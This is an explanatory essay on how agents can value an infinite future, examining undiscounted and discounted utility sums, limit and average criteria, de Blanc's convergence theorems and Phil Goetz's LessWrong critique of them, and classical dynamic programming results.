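# Is the undiscounted sum of expected utility the only coherent basis for decisions over an infinite future?

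## What does it mean to value an endless future?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among options when it cares about the results and may not know what they will be. In the simplest version, the agent makes one choice and gets one result. But in many problems in economics, engineering and ethics, a choice keeps having effects. For example, a government's savings rule might make people better or worse off in every later year. We can add up these effects if there is a last year, but otherwise the total may be infinite or never approach any fixed value, and the theorist has to say what the agent should compare instead.

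People have proposed several ways for an agent to value an endless future. The agent could use the plain total of benefits wherever one exists, or shrink later benefits at a fixed rate so that the total stays finite. It could also consider only the level at which benefits eventually settle, or take an average per period. Phil Goetz, a writer on the online forum LessWrong, claimed that only the plain total and the shrunken one are relevant to decision theory. Assessing that claim takes some care because "sum" and "limit" each have two meanings in this debate.

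### Histories, policies and utilities

We divide time into steps numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end. A *history* is everything that happens at every step. The agent cannot choose a history directly, because what happens also depends on the rest of the world. Instead it chooses a *policy*, a rule that gives its action after every possible finite past. These pasts are finite because the agent has only ever seen finitely many steps, however long it has been running. If the agent knew exactly how the world would respond, each policy would lead to one history. Usually it doesn't know, so each policy has a range of possible histories, some more probable than others.

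A *stage utility* measures how good a single time step is. A *history utility* is one number for the whole history, and it does not have to be computed from stage utilities.

In *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey of methods for planning under uncertainty, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) begin with a value function that assigns a real number to each whole history, or possible course of events. The agent prefers one history to another exactly when its number is higher. Writing down a separate number for every history is impractical, so they then simplify by assigning rewards and costs to the stages of a history. They call a value function *additive* if the value of a history is the sum of the rewards minus the costs at its stages.

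Their running example is an office robot that receives a reward of 10 at each stage where no mail is waiting and it is carrying none. Suppose mail arrives, and the robot picks it up, makes two moves to the user's office and hands it over. This takes six stages, and the robot is rewarded only at the first and last, for a total of 20. Subtracting 1 for each of the four actions that take effort leaves 16.

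The additive form can't directly express some preferences, as Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the user wants no letter to sit undelivered for more than ten minutes. A snapshot of the mailroom doesn't show whether the robot has met that wish. The modeller can restore additivity by including the waiting time in the description of each stage, but this creates many more possible stages and makes the model clumsier.

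The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz draws the same distinction in *Aggregating utility across time*, using chess as an example. We can assign a player some utility at each move and add it up, or treat the entire game as a single outcome whose utility reflects how much the player prefers it to other games. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply the second approach to AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of a learning agent. The original AIXI maximizes a discounted total of rewards. Wyeth and Hutter allow a much wider class of utility functions on histories, which includes the discounted total as a special case.

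In symbols, write $h$ for a history, $U(h)$ for its history utility and $u_t$ for the stage utility at time $t$. The endless list $u_0, u_1, u_2, \dots$ is the *utility stream*. Its *partial sum* up to time $T$ is

$$S_T = u_0 + u_1 + \dots + u_T .$$

Partial sums always exist, since each has finitely many terms. The *undiscounted sum* is the number that $S_T$ approaches as $T$ grows, if there is one; if $S_T$ eventually passes every finite bound and stays above it, the usual convention is to call the sum infinite. The *long-run average* is whatever $S_T/(T+1)$ approaches. The *discounted sum* is

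$$u_0 + \delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \delta^3 u_3 + \dots$$

where the *discount factor* $\delta$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 0.9$, a benefit one step away counts for nine tenths of its size, a benefit ten steps away for about 35 per cent, and a benefit a hundred steps away for less than a three-hundredth of one per cent.

Those weights shrink fast enough to keep the total bounded. If no stage utility exceeds $M$, the discounted sum cannot exceed $M/(1-\delta)$, or $10M$ when $\delta = 0.9$. Boutilier and colleagues calculate that their robot's first six stages are worth 12.2 at that discount factor, including a deduction for one further action at the sixth stage. The entire endless history is worth less than 66 even if the robot earns its 10 at every later step.

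### A sum over time and a sum over possibilities

An agent that is unsure which history it will get needs another operation. Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, describe expected value in the standard way, as a probability-weighted sum of the values of the possible outcomes. For a policy $\pi$, that is

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid \pi)\, U(h).$$

Expected utility is a sum with one term for each possible history (or an integral, if there are too many histories to list), while the undiscounted sum has one term for each time step within a history. If the agent's utility for a history is additive over time steps, the sum over time steps appears inside the sum over histories, and the two are easy to confuse.

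A small example from Wyeth and Hutter has both at work. An agent has two actions. The first pays 1. The second pays 2, but each time the agent uses it there is an even chance that everything ends before the payment arrives. Number the steps from 1 and give step $t$ the weight $1/2^t$. Always taking the safe action is worth $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$. Always taking the risky one is worth 2/3: at step $t$ the payment of 2 has a time weight of $1/2^t$, and the chance of lasting long enough to receive it is also $1/2^t$, so the terms are $2/4 + 2/16 + 2/64 + \dots$

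The two factors of $1/2^t$ are unrelated. One expresses how much the agent cares about later steps, and the other how likely it is to reach them. Without the time weights, the risky policy's expected total is still finite, at 2, while the safe policy's total becomes infinite.

The sum over time and the sum over outcomes can each diverge on its own. A riskless income of 1 per step has an infinite total over time. The sum over outcomes diverges in the St Petersburg gamble, which Bernoulli discussed in 1738, even if the gamble pays out immediately. In this version, the agent receives $2^n$ at time 0 with probability $1/2^n$, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, and nothing afterwards. Each possible history has a finite total, but the expected utility is $1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$. Discounting doesn't change this, because every payment arrives at time 0, where the weight is $\delta^0 = 1$.

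*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) concerns the second kind of failure. De Blanc's agent gives some probability to every computable way its environment might behave, and its utility function takes a whole infinite sequence of perceptions as input, without dividing it into stages. He proves that if this utility function is computable and has no upper bound, no policy has a finite expected utility. The series in his proof runs over possible environments, not time steps.

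Time steps also have a natural order, which possible worlds lack, so it makes sense to ask how the running total changes over time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?* illustrated why order matters with the series $1 - 1 + 1 - 1 + \dots$, whose partial sums alternate between 1 and 0. Swapping some neighbouring terms gives $1 + 1 - 1 - 1 + 1 + 1 - \dots$, whose partial sums range from 0 to 2. One can at least argue that the first arrangement is the right one if the terms are moments, but it is hard to see what would make any arrangement right if they are possible worlds.

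### Two meanings of "limit"

The phrase "the value the series converges to" is also ambiguous. In the stream 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the stage utilities approach 0, while their partial sums (1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, ...) approach 2. Mathematicians would normally take the phrase to mean 2, which is the undiscounted sum. It could also mean 0, the level at which the agent's stage utilities settle. Ranking streams by that level is the *limit criterion*.

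Each stage utility is the difference between two neighbouring partial sums, $u_T = S_T - S_{T-1}$. If the partial sums converge to a finite number, neighbouring ones become nearly equal, so the stage utilities must shrink to 0. Every stream with a finite undiscounted sum therefore has a limit of 0, and the limit criterion cannot distinguish a stream that adds up to 2 from one that adds up to two million. A stream whose stage utilities converge to any other limit has an infinite sum, positive or negative.

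### Three streams

Three streams illustrate the disagreements. Stream P gives 10 at time 0 and nothing afterwards. Stream Q gives 0 at times 0 to 99 and 1 at every later time. Stream R is the sum of P and Q, so it gives 10 at time 0, nothing at times 1 to 99, and 1 at every later time. For now there is no uncertainty, so the sum over possibilities has only one term and can be ignored.

| Stream | Undiscounted sum | Discounted sum (δ = 0.9) | Limit of the stage utilities | Long-run average |
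|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Q | infinite | about 0.00027 | 1 | 1 |
| R | infinite | about 10.00027 | 1 | 1 |

The partial sums of P are 10 at every time. Those of Q are 0 up to time 99 and $T - 99$ after that, so they equal P's at time 109 and exceed them from time 110 onwards. The discounted sum of Q is $0.9^{100}/(1 - 0.9)$, which is only about 0.0003 because Q's first nonzero term comes at time 100. By time 999, the average is 0.90 for Q and 0.91 for R. Q's average keeps rising towards 1, and the gap between the two averages, $10/(T+1)$, tends to 0.

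On P against Q, the discounted sum is alone in favouring P. It is hard to call that a plain mistake, since an agent might really care that little about what happens after a hundred steps. (It might also not, and then 0.9 is the wrong discount factor for it.)

Comparing Q with R is more awkward. R is better by 10 at time 0 and never worse after that, yet the two tie on the undiscounted sum, the limit and the average. Only the discounted column shows the difference.

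These ties violate a principle that Toby Ord calls Strong Pareto in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025). Under this principle, one stream is better overall than another if it is at least as good at every time and strictly better at some time. Ord's example compares 1, 1, 1, ... with 0, 1, 1, .... The first stream is clearly better, but the standard sum and the standard average again rank the two as equal.

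The ties have different causes. The average leaves out the 10 because any finite amount spread over endlessly many steps averages to zero. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) makes the general point that the infinitely long tail of rewards determines the average, whereas a discounted value also depends on the early rewards. The limit leaves out the 10 because, by definition, it doesn't depend on any finite stretch. The undiscounted sum includes the 10, but Q's total is already infinite and standard arithmetic has only one positive infinity, so adding 10 doesn't change it. Tarsney and Wilkinson describe the same effect on a larger scale. If the future contains infinite value and people can have only finite effects, nothing anyone does changes the total.

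The tie on the undiscounted sum also depends, oddly, on where the scale of stage utility has its zero. Expected utility theory usually treats the zero as arbitrary, like the zero of the Celsius scale, but Schwarz shows that a theorist who adds stages can't. Eleven stages worth 1 each total more than a single stage worth 10, but if we subtract 2 from every stage, the long life totals −11 and the short one 8.

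The same problem arises for endless streams, even though they all have the same length. Suppose we subtract 1 from every stage of each stream. Q becomes a hundred stages at −1 followed by zeros, with a sum of −100. R becomes 9, then ninety-nine stages at −1, then zeros, with a sum of −90. Q and R no longer tie, and R leads by 10, as it should. But P becomes 9 followed by −1 forever, and its sum drops to minus infinity. The shift doesn't change the ranking in any other column. A defender of the undiscounted sum therefore cannot choose the zero point arbitrarily, as is usually allowed, and needs one that means something, such as a moment that is neither good nor bad for anyone.

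Is an agent that is indifferent between Q and R incoherent, or merely foolish? Here, an agent is coherent if its preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that it ranks policies as if by the probability-weighted average of some history utility. Strong Pareto and other demands on how an agent treats different times are extra requirements that need their own arguments. The question is whether coherence in this narrow sense requires the agent's history utility to be the undiscounted sum of stage utilities, or whether it allows other ways of valuing an endless future.

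## Who claimed that only the sum and the discounted sum count, and does the argument hold?

Goetz made the claim in the comments under his own post, *Is your time-discounting function a value, or a value parameter?* The exchange took place no later than 30 May 2011, since he refers to it in a follow-up post, *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?*, that was online by then.

In the original post, Goetz asked whether an agent's discounting of the future is one of its values or only a setting it uses when applying them. His rule of thumb was that anything mathematically wrong is an error and so can't be a value. By that rule, an agent may either use a fixed discount factor (exponential discounting) or not discount at all. He thought any other pattern leads to inconsistencies, such as preferences that reverse as time passes. One commenter replied that any pattern of weights would avoid the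 reversals if the weights were tied to fixed dates instead of to distance from the present.

Goetz favoured the plain sum and the discounted sum before anyone brought up convergence. A commenter called endoself then wrote that utility functions do not converge even with time discounting, and linked to a paper by Peter de Blanc. Another reader objected that the paper's claim covers only the *expected value* of *unbounded* utility functions, and endoself conceded that the comment had been too broad. Goetz said that he had read the paper the week before and that its result does not hold with discounting.

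De Blanc wrote two papers with nearly the same title. Goetz had read and criticised the one from 2009, but endoself had linked the one from 2007. A commenter noticed because Goetz cited a theorem on page 4, and the linked paper has no page 4. Goetz accepted the correction and said he expected the later paper to generalise the earlier one.

### The expected sum and the expected limit

Goetz complained that de Blanc had not defined "expected value", and considered two possible meanings. In both, each possible future is a sequence of utilities, one for each time, and the agent has a probability for each sequence. The agent could add up each sequence and average the totals, which gives an expected sum, or it could average the values that the sequences converge to. Goetz assumed that de Blanc meant the expected sum, because an agent using the alternative would care only about the infinite future.

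Judging by his reason, Goetz must have been thinking of the limit criterion when he said "converges". An agent that maximizes the total of a convergent series does care about the present, because the total gives full weight to the early terms.

He ended his longest criticism of the 2009 theorem by writing that one should compute either the sum or a time-discounted sum, and that "no other computations are relevant to decision theory". Elsewhere in the thread he was milder. He called the expected limit a peculiar way to do utility calculations, the opposite of time discounting, but thought it would probably be consistent with de Blanc's paper as well.

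Goetz's only argument for this was that the limit ignores the present, so the agent must use the sum, perhaps with discounting. This process of elimination works only if there was no third candidate. He was trying to interpret a particular paper, so we can check whether its expected utility is either of the two he considered.

### What de Blanc proved

In de Blanc's 2009 paper, an agent outputs an action in each cycle and the environment then returns a perception, both coded as natural numbers. An environment is a function that gives the next perception for any finite list of actions so far. An environment $q$ and a policy $\pi$ together determine the agent's entire infinite sequence of perceptions, $x(q,\pi)$.

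The agent evaluates a policy by averaging the utility $U$ of that whole sequence over the environments it might be in:

$$EU(\pi) = \sum_q \Pr(q \mid \text{past})\, U(x(q,\pi)).$$

(De Blanc puts uncomputable environments into a separate term, which we can ignore here.)

De Blanc then assumes that every computable environment, one that a computer program could simulate, has a positive probability. He also assumes that some computable function takes the program for an environment and returns a positive number no larger than that environment's probability. In his example, he gives program number $i$ a weight of $2^{-i}$ and rescales the weights to add up to 1.

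He assumes that the utility function $U$ is "computably unbounded from above". This requires a program that takes finite beginnings of perception sequences and, for at least some of them, outputs a utility level that every continuation reaches or exceeds. These levels must have no upper bound.

A simple utility function satisfies this. The agent cares only about the first number it perceives, and $U$ equals that number. If the first perception is 7, every continuation has a utility of 7, but the first perception could have been any natural number, however large. This first-number agent isn't de Blanc's example, but it is useful for testing Goetz's claims about the theorem.

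Such an agent has no finite expected utility because of programs of the form "find perceptions that guarantee a utility above $n^2$, and show them to the agent whatever it does". These programs differ only in the number $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ digits to write in binary. If each extra digit halves a program's probability, the program for $n$ has a probability of about $1/n$, up to a constant factor, and adds about $n^2 \times 1/n = n$ to the expected utility. For $n = 1{,}000$, for example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a million adds 1,000. Larger values of $n$ add more, so the contributions have no finite sum.

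Probabilities of exactly $1/n$ would add up to more than 1, so the actual probabilities must be slightly smaller. Dividing $1/n$ by $(\log n)^2$ is enough, and the contributions still grow without limit.

One could also try to escape by choosing probabilities that fall much faster. With a probability of $1/n^4$, for example, the contribution is only $1/n^2$, and those contributions do have a finite total. De Blanc's proof rules out this escape for any prior that meets his assumptions. It goes roughly as follows:

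1. List all computer programs, and let $B(j)$ be the largest number that any of the first $j$ programs outputs before halting. Whatever computable function of $j$ we choose, $B(j)$ exceeds it for infinitely many values of $j$.
2. For each $j$, construct an environment whose perceptions guarantee a utility of at least $B(j)$. This is possible because a program can search for beginnings that guarantee any required level.
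3. The agent's probability for that environment has a computable lower bound. One divided by this bound is also computable, so $B(j)$ exceeds it infinitely often.
4. Each time that happens, the environment's utility multiplied by its probability is at least 1. The series for expected utility therefore has infinitely many terms of at least 1, and it cannot have a finite sum.

The environments in step 2 ignore the agent's actions, so the argument applies equally to every policy. By de Blanc's Theorem 1, if $U$ is computably unbounded from above on the sequences that fit the agent's past, then the expected utility of any policy is either $+\infty$ or undefined. As corollaries, expected utility is $-\infty$ or undefined if $U$ is computably unbounded from below, and undefined if $U$ is computably unbounded in both directions. In each case the agent can't use expected utility to choose between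 policies.

This problem comes from combining unbounded utility with a prior that must give every computable environment some probability and must not let that probability fall too fast. Unbounded utility alone is not enough. If an agent expects a utility of $n$ with probability $1/2^n$, for $n = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, its expected utility is only 2. One commenter on *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* thought the demands on the prior made the result easy to oversell. The agent has to be able to compute a probability for each program even when it can't tell whether the program describes a meaningful hypothesis. That is a fair criticism of the prior, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to keep such a prior.

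De Blanc suggests four changes that would avoid the result:

- *Let utility depend on something other than perceptions.* He admits that his setup is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends, and not about the family and friends themselves. With a different kind of utility function, expected utility might or might not be finite.
- *Use an uncomputable utility function.* His example is Kolmogorov complexity, which for a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it. It has no upper bound, but he says that every policy would have a finite expected utility. Short programs can't produce very complex sequences, so the agent can only get high utility from environments that its prior makes improbable.
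- *Consider fewer environments.* The agent would give some computable environments a probability of zero.
- *Use a bounded utility function.* De Blanc thinks this may be the simplest approach, and it guarantees convergence.

A commenter on Goetz's follow-up post pointed out a problem with considering fewer environments. The agent would give zero probability to hypotheses that are implausible but that no evidence has absolutely ruled out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold at all times except on October 21, 2011.

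### The same problem without any time

The theorem is not about time, which is easier to see in the paper endoself actually linked, De Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). In it, an agent submits one natural number to its environment and gets one back, and utility depends on the number it gets back. The agent again gives positive probability to every computable environment that fits its observations, with a computable lower bound on those probabilities. De Blanc proves that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

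There is no stream of utilities here, so there is nothing to discount. Manfred, another commenter in the original thread, told Goetz that discounting did not seem to affect the result. Someone else explained why at length: the paper models the environment's immediate response to an action, and the expectations fail to exist even before one considers an infinite future. Replacing that single response with an endless stream might make things worse, this commenter wrote, but couldn't make them better. (He or she then thought of a possible exception, which comes up below.)

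Goetz next tried to refute the 2007 theorem directly in *A simple counterexample to deBlanc 2007?* He listed infinitely many hypotheses, gave hypothesis number $i$ a probability of $3/4^i$, and arranged that its output could never exceed $2^i$. With utility equal to output, the expected utility is at most

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \frac{3}{4^i}\, 2^i = 3\left(\frac12 + \frac14 + \frac18 + \dots\right) = 3.$$

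Goetz's arithmetic is right, but he chose the list of hypotheses himself, while de Blanc's theorem requires the list to include every computable function that agrees with the data. A commenter altered hypothesis 4's output for all the inputs that the agent had not yet tried. The altered function fits the data as well as the original, so the agent has to give it some probability, but Goetz had left it off his list. Goetz agreed that this probably defeated his counterexample.

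In the same discussion he described the 2007 paper as timeless, but he still thought the 2009 paper assumed there was no time discounting. He also thought it assumed what it was trying to prove, though he said he was less sure of this because he hadn't looked closely enough and de Blanc was usually accurate.

### Did de Blanc assume his conclusion?

The charge of circularity rests on a misreading of "computably unbounded from above." Goetz took the term to mean that continuing a finite sequence never lowers its utility, and that for any given level, some finite sequence has a utility above it. He inferred that utility must rise to infinity along every possible sequence. If that were so, the theorem would be trivial, since every policy would be certain to produce infinite utility.

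But the number that de Blanc attaches to a finite beginning is a guaranteed minimum for the utility of its continuations, not utility the agent has already received. The program doesn't need to report a minimum for every beginning, and the minimum doesn't need to rise as the sequence gets longer. For the first-number agent whose first perception is 7, the minimum is 7 after one step and still 7 after a million steps. Every sequence has a finite utility, but no single number is at least as large as all of these utilities.

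Goetz's inference fails even on his own paraphrase of the definition. If the utility of a beginning is its first number, then no beginning has more utility than its continuations, and some beginnings have utility above any level we like. Yet utility doesn't grow to infinity along any sequence, because all the beginnings of a sequence have the same first number.

### Is de Blanc's utility a sum or a limit?

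De Blanc's $U$ is a history utility. Goetz read it as the sum of the utilities of longer and longer beginnings of a sequence, but de Blanc's definition doesn't require $U$ to come from such a sum.

So the process of elimination left out the option that de Blanc used. The first-number agent cares only about the present, which is the reverse of what Goetz feared from the expected limit. Its utility is neither a sum over all time steps nor the level that later utilities approach, but its expected utility at the start is still infinite under de Blanc's prior.

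There is a limit in de Blanc's paper, and it is possible to confuse it with the one Goetz rejected. De Blanc calls $U$ computable if a program can calculate a lower and an upper bound on $U$ from any finite beginning, and both bounds approach the true value as the beginning gets longer. Suppose every perception is 0 or 1, and

$$U = \frac{x_1}{2} + \frac{x_2}{4} + \frac{x_3}{8} + \dots$$

If the first perception is 1, $U$ must be between 1/2 and 1. If the next is 0, $U$ must be between 1/2 and 3/4, and so on. The first perception affects the limit of these estimates as much as all later ones together. An agent can therefore value a history by such a limit and still care a great deal about the present. The present becomes irrelevant only when the limit is that of the separate stage utilities.

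### What discounting can do about it

Goetz's proposed repair does work under a further assumption. Suppose that at each time $t$ the stage utility is never larger in size than $c^t$, for some fixed number $c$. An agent with a discount factor $\delta$ small enough that $\delta c < 1$ then has a discounted sum no larger in size than

$$1 + \delta c + (\delta c)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\delta c}.$$

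If stage utilities can grow by 5 per cent per step and $\delta = 0.9$, then $\delta c = 0.945$ and no history can be worth more than about 18.2, so every policy has an expected utility. This doesn't contradict de Blanc, because discounting makes $U$ a bounded function of histories, and he had already suggested using a bounded function.

Discounting need not be exponential to keep the total bounded. The commenter who had said that a stream could not make things better made an exception for the case where the utility of any bounded region of spacetime is itself bounded. The commenter suggested that exponential discounting might help in that case, and so might weights as weak as $1/t^2$, though probably not $1/t$. That guess is right for a stream with bounded stage utilities. The weights $1, 1/4, 1/9, \dots$ add up to about 1.64, so the weighted total is bounded, while $1, 1/2, 1/3, \dots$ have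 no finite sum.

The bound also has to be the same for all histories, which Goetz's version doesn't ensure. He required utilities to stay below $c^t$ only after some time $n$, so earlier utilities can be arbitrarily large. The St Petersburg gamble satisfies his condition from time 1 onwards, because every payment arrives at time 0, yet its expected utility is infinite at any discount factor.

Postponing the utility doesn't help if a single step can still have arbitrarily large utility. If the agent multiplies utility at time $t$ by $\delta^t$, a program can produce a utility of $n^2/\delta^t$ at that time, which is worth $n^2$ after discounting. For a fixed delay, the program needs only a fixed number of extra instructions to do this. A commenter told Goetz in the thread that the utilities grow across the space of hypotheses, not over time, and that controlling them would take an uncomputable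 weighting.

Goetz expected real-world utilities to stay below some exponential limit. In an earlier post, *Rationalists don't care about the future*, he had argued that exponential discounting outweighs even the gains from colonising space at the speed of light. He may be right about how fast real utilities can grow, but an agent with de Blanc's prior also gives some probability to environments where they grow faster, including ones where physics works differently. To use Goetz's limit, the agent would have to give all those environments zero probability, or use a utility function that doesn't respond to growth above the limit.

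### Utilities between −1 and 1

Just before his claim about decision theory, Goetz remarked that if one computes the sum, expected utility can diverge even when the utility function is bounded between −1 and 1. This is true of stage utilities, as in the earlier examples of a steady income of 1 per step and the series $1 - 1 + 1 - \dots$.

It is false of history utilities. If $U(h)$ is between −1 and 1 for every history, then

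$$\sum_h \Pr(h \mid \pi)\,|U(h)| \;\le\; \sum_h \Pr(h \mid \pi) = 1,$$

so the expected utility exists and is also between −1 and 1. The order in which one adds the histories makes no difference, because the absolute values have a finite sum. De Blanc's $U$ is a history utility, so Goetz's remark doesn't threaten his suggestion that the agent should use a bounded one.

The remark does raise a problem for Goetz's own preferred quantities. If an agent with de Blanc's prior has stage utilities between 0 and 1 and maximizes their undiscounted sum, every policy has an infinite expected sum. This is because one computable environment gives the agent a utility of 1 at every step whatever it does, and the agent must assign that environment positive probability as long as its observations are consistent with it. With discounting, the expected sum is finite. Expected limits are also finite, at least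 when the stage utilities converge, because their limit must lie between 0 and 1.

Convergence therefore gives Goetz no reason to accept the undiscounted sum and reject the limit. His other reason, that an agent using the limit would ignore the present, is an objection to the agent's preferences. He would need a further argument to show that those preferences violate the axioms of expected utility theory.

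## When does the undiscounted sum exist, and when can it choose?

An agent can rank policies by their undiscounted sums only if those sums exist. Even then, the best policies may tie, or there may be no best policy. Whether a stream has a sum depends on how its stage utilities behave as time goes on, and there are five main cases:

| Case | Example | Undiscounted sum | Possible sums if we reorder the terms |
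|---|---|---|---|
| The utilities soon become zero | 3, 2, 0, 0, 0, ... | 5 | 5 |
| The series converges absolutely | 1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8, ... | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| All utilities have one sign | 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | infinite | infinite |
| The sum depends on the order | 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4, ... | about 0.69 | any number, ±infinity or none |
| The partial sums oscillate | 1, −1, 1, −1, ... | none | ±infinity or none |

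### Finite totals

If the process ends, or nothing of value happens after some time, the infinite sum reduces to a finite one. But if the length of the process is random, the expected total can be infinite even though every history has a finite total. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until the process stops, and the probability that it lasts more than $n$ steps is $1/(n+1)$. The process is certain to stop eventually, but the expected total is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which is infinite.

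A limit on the expected length prevents this. If every policy ends within 50 steps on average, and no stage utility exceeds 10 in absolute value, then no expected total can exceed 500 in absolute value. According to *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, the mathematician Peter Whittle used such a uniform bound on the expected time to termination to study problems with infinitely many states and actions.

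An infinite stream can also have a finite total. Lauwers and Vallentyne's *Value without Absolute Convergence* (2011) gives the example 1, −1/2, 1/4, −1/8 and so on, which adds up to 2/3. If we ignore the minus signs, the terms add up to 2. A series is *absolutely convergent* if its sum is still finite when we ignore the signs, and reordering such a series never changes its total. Hordijk's *Convergent Dynamic Programming* studies decision problems in which the total absolute return is finite for every policy, so the sum always exists and doesn't depend on the order of its terms.

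### Utilities of one sign

If no stage utility is negative, the partial sums never fall. They either approach a finite number or grow without bound, so the undiscounted sum always exists if we allow it to be infinite. If no stage utility is positive, the sum likewise always exists if we allow it to be minus infinity.

Dynamic programming is the mathematics of choosing actions step by step. Its classical results on undiscounted sums come from the 1960s. David Blackwell studied the positive case, where the agent collects rewards of zero or more, and Ralph Strauch studied the negative case, where it pays costs of zero or more. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, gives short proofs of their main theorems for problems with finitely many actions and at most countably many states. (A state describes everything about the present that affects what can happen next.)

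Let $V(i)$ be the best expected total from state $i$, meaning the lowest number that no policy exceeds. Both theorems use the *optimality equation*

$$V(i) = \max_a \Big[ R(i,a) + \sum_j P_{ij}(a)\, V(j) \Big],$$

where $R(i,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ and $P_{ij}(a)$ is the probability that this action leads to state $j$. In the negative case $R$ is zero or below.

Blackwell's theorem gives a test for a policy we already have. In the positive case, a policy is optimal if and only if its own expected totals satisfy the equation. Ross applies this to a gambler who wants to reach a fortune of $N$ before going broke. Reaching $N$ pays 1 and nothing else pays anything, so the expected total is the probability of success. With fair bets, a gambler who has $i$ and always bets 1 succeeds with probability $i/N$. Betting $k$ once and then going back to bets of 1 succeeds with probability

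$$\frac12 \cdot \frac{i+k}{N} + \frac12 \cdot \frac{i-k}{N} = \frac{i}{N}.$$

No single change of bet helps, and by Blackwell's theorem no other policy helps either.

The test fails in the negative case, as Ross's counterexample shows. An agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or move, for a reward of −1, to a state where all later rewards are 0. The policy of always moving has a total reward of −1. It satisfies the equation, because staying for one step and then moving also gives −1. But staying forever is better, with a total of 0.

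By Strauch's theorem, an agent in the negative case that knows $V$ and always takes an action that is best according to the optimality equation follows an optimal policy. With finitely many actions there is always such an action, so an optimal policy always exists. This method can fail in the positive case, as in the example below of an agent that waits forever.

The asymmetry comes from the rewards that follow the first $n$ steps. To prove Blackwell's theorem, Ross lets a rival policy run for $n$ steps and then switches to the policy that passed the test. This combination does no better than the tested policy. If later rewards can't be negative, the rival's first $n$ steps alone do no better either, and letting $n$ grow without limit extends the result to the rival's whole run. If later rewards are negative, dropping them overstates the rival's value, so the argument fails.

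In the proof of Strauch's theorem, the agent follows the recipe for $n$ steps and then switches to a nearly optimal policy. The total cost is nearly minimal, and dropping the costs after the switch can only lower it. But with rewards, everything valuable might come after the switch. Ross rules this out by adding the condition that the expected value of the best total still available after $n$ steps approaches 0 as $n$ grows. Under this condition, the recipe also works in the positive case.

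Blackwell also showed that if a positive problem with countably many states has an optimal policy, it has an optimal *stationary* policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. *On Stationary Policies* (Orkin, 1974) extended this result to a much larger class of state spaces. For any probability distribution over starting states, some stationary policy is optimal with probability 1.

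An agent can try to find the best total over an infinite future by solving longer and longer finite problems. *A Note on Positive Dynamic Programming* describes this method as well known to work in the positive case with countably many states. Ross warns that it need not work in the negative case. Suppose an agent must choose a number $k$ and will lose 1 after $k$ steps. It can avoid the loss over any finite period by choosing a large enough $k$, but over an infinite future it loses 1 whatever it chooses.

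### When the order matters

The alternating harmonic series 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on has a finite sum, but not if we ignore the signs. In its usual order it adds up to ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69. To see how another order gives a different total, write out the series, then half of it with zeros in between, and add the two lines term by term:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\ln 2 &= 1 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 + \tfrac15 - \tfrac16 + \tfrac17 - \tfrac18 + \dots\\
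\tfrac12 \ln 2 &= 0 + \tfrac12 + 0 - \tfrac14 + 0 + \tfrac16 + 0 - \tfrac18 + \dots\\
\tfrac32 \ln 2 &= 1 + 0 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac15 + 0 + \tfrac17 - \tfrac14 + \dots
\end{aligned}
$$

Apart from the zeros, the last line has the same terms as the first, but with two positive terms before each negative one. Its total is about 1.04.

We can also get any other total by reordering the terms. The positive terms alone sum to infinity, and the negative terms alone sum to minus infinity. To reach 100, we add positive terms until the total passes 100, then negative terms until it falls below, and repeat. The terms shrink towards zero, so the overshoots do too. This is Riemann's rearrangement theorem, and it applies to every *conditionally convergent* series, meaning one that converges but not absolutely.

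The value of a conditionally convergent sum depends on the order of its terms. Stage utilities can be added in order of time, but the mathematics gives no order for adding over possible environments. So if an agent's expected utility is a conditionally convergent sum over environments, it has no definite value unless an order is chosen on other grounds.

Lauwers and Vallentyne argue that an option's value depends on where its parts are located as well as on how large they are. To value an option whose parts are located in time, they propose starting with a finite interval and extending it until it has covered every time. The interval must not have gaps, because nobody can live through two moments without living through the ones between. If every permissible way of extending it leads to the same total, that total is the option's value. Otherwise the value is at least partly indeterminate.

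Lauwers and Vallentyne apply this to the stream 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1 and so on. Its partial sums rise without limit in that order, but they fall without limit if the same terms are rearranged as 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1 and so on. Because the locations here are times, Lauwers and Vallentyne ignore the second order and conclude that the stream is infinitely better than a stream of zeros. They allow every order if the locations are people, and a conditionally convergent total then has no determinate value.

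If time has no beginning either, they also require each interval to extend equally far in both directions from a fixed point. This rule makes a history with −1 on every past day and 2 on every later day infinitely good. But it doesn't settle the value of a history with −1 on every past day and 1 on every later day. Centering the intervals on the last bad day gives −1, centering them one day earlier gives −3, and other centers give totals as high or as low as one likes. They accept that there is no fact about this history's value.

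Using time in this way seems to conflict with one attraction of the undiscounted sum, which is that a benefit counts the same whenever it arrives. Moving the benefits and harms in the alternating harmonic series to different dates can raise the total by half, although every one of them still occurs. Lauwers and Vallentyne would answer that they are making a normative claim about time's structure, not a mathematical one about sets of numbers. That answer is consistent, but an agent who accepts it can't defend the sum by saying that dates don't matter.

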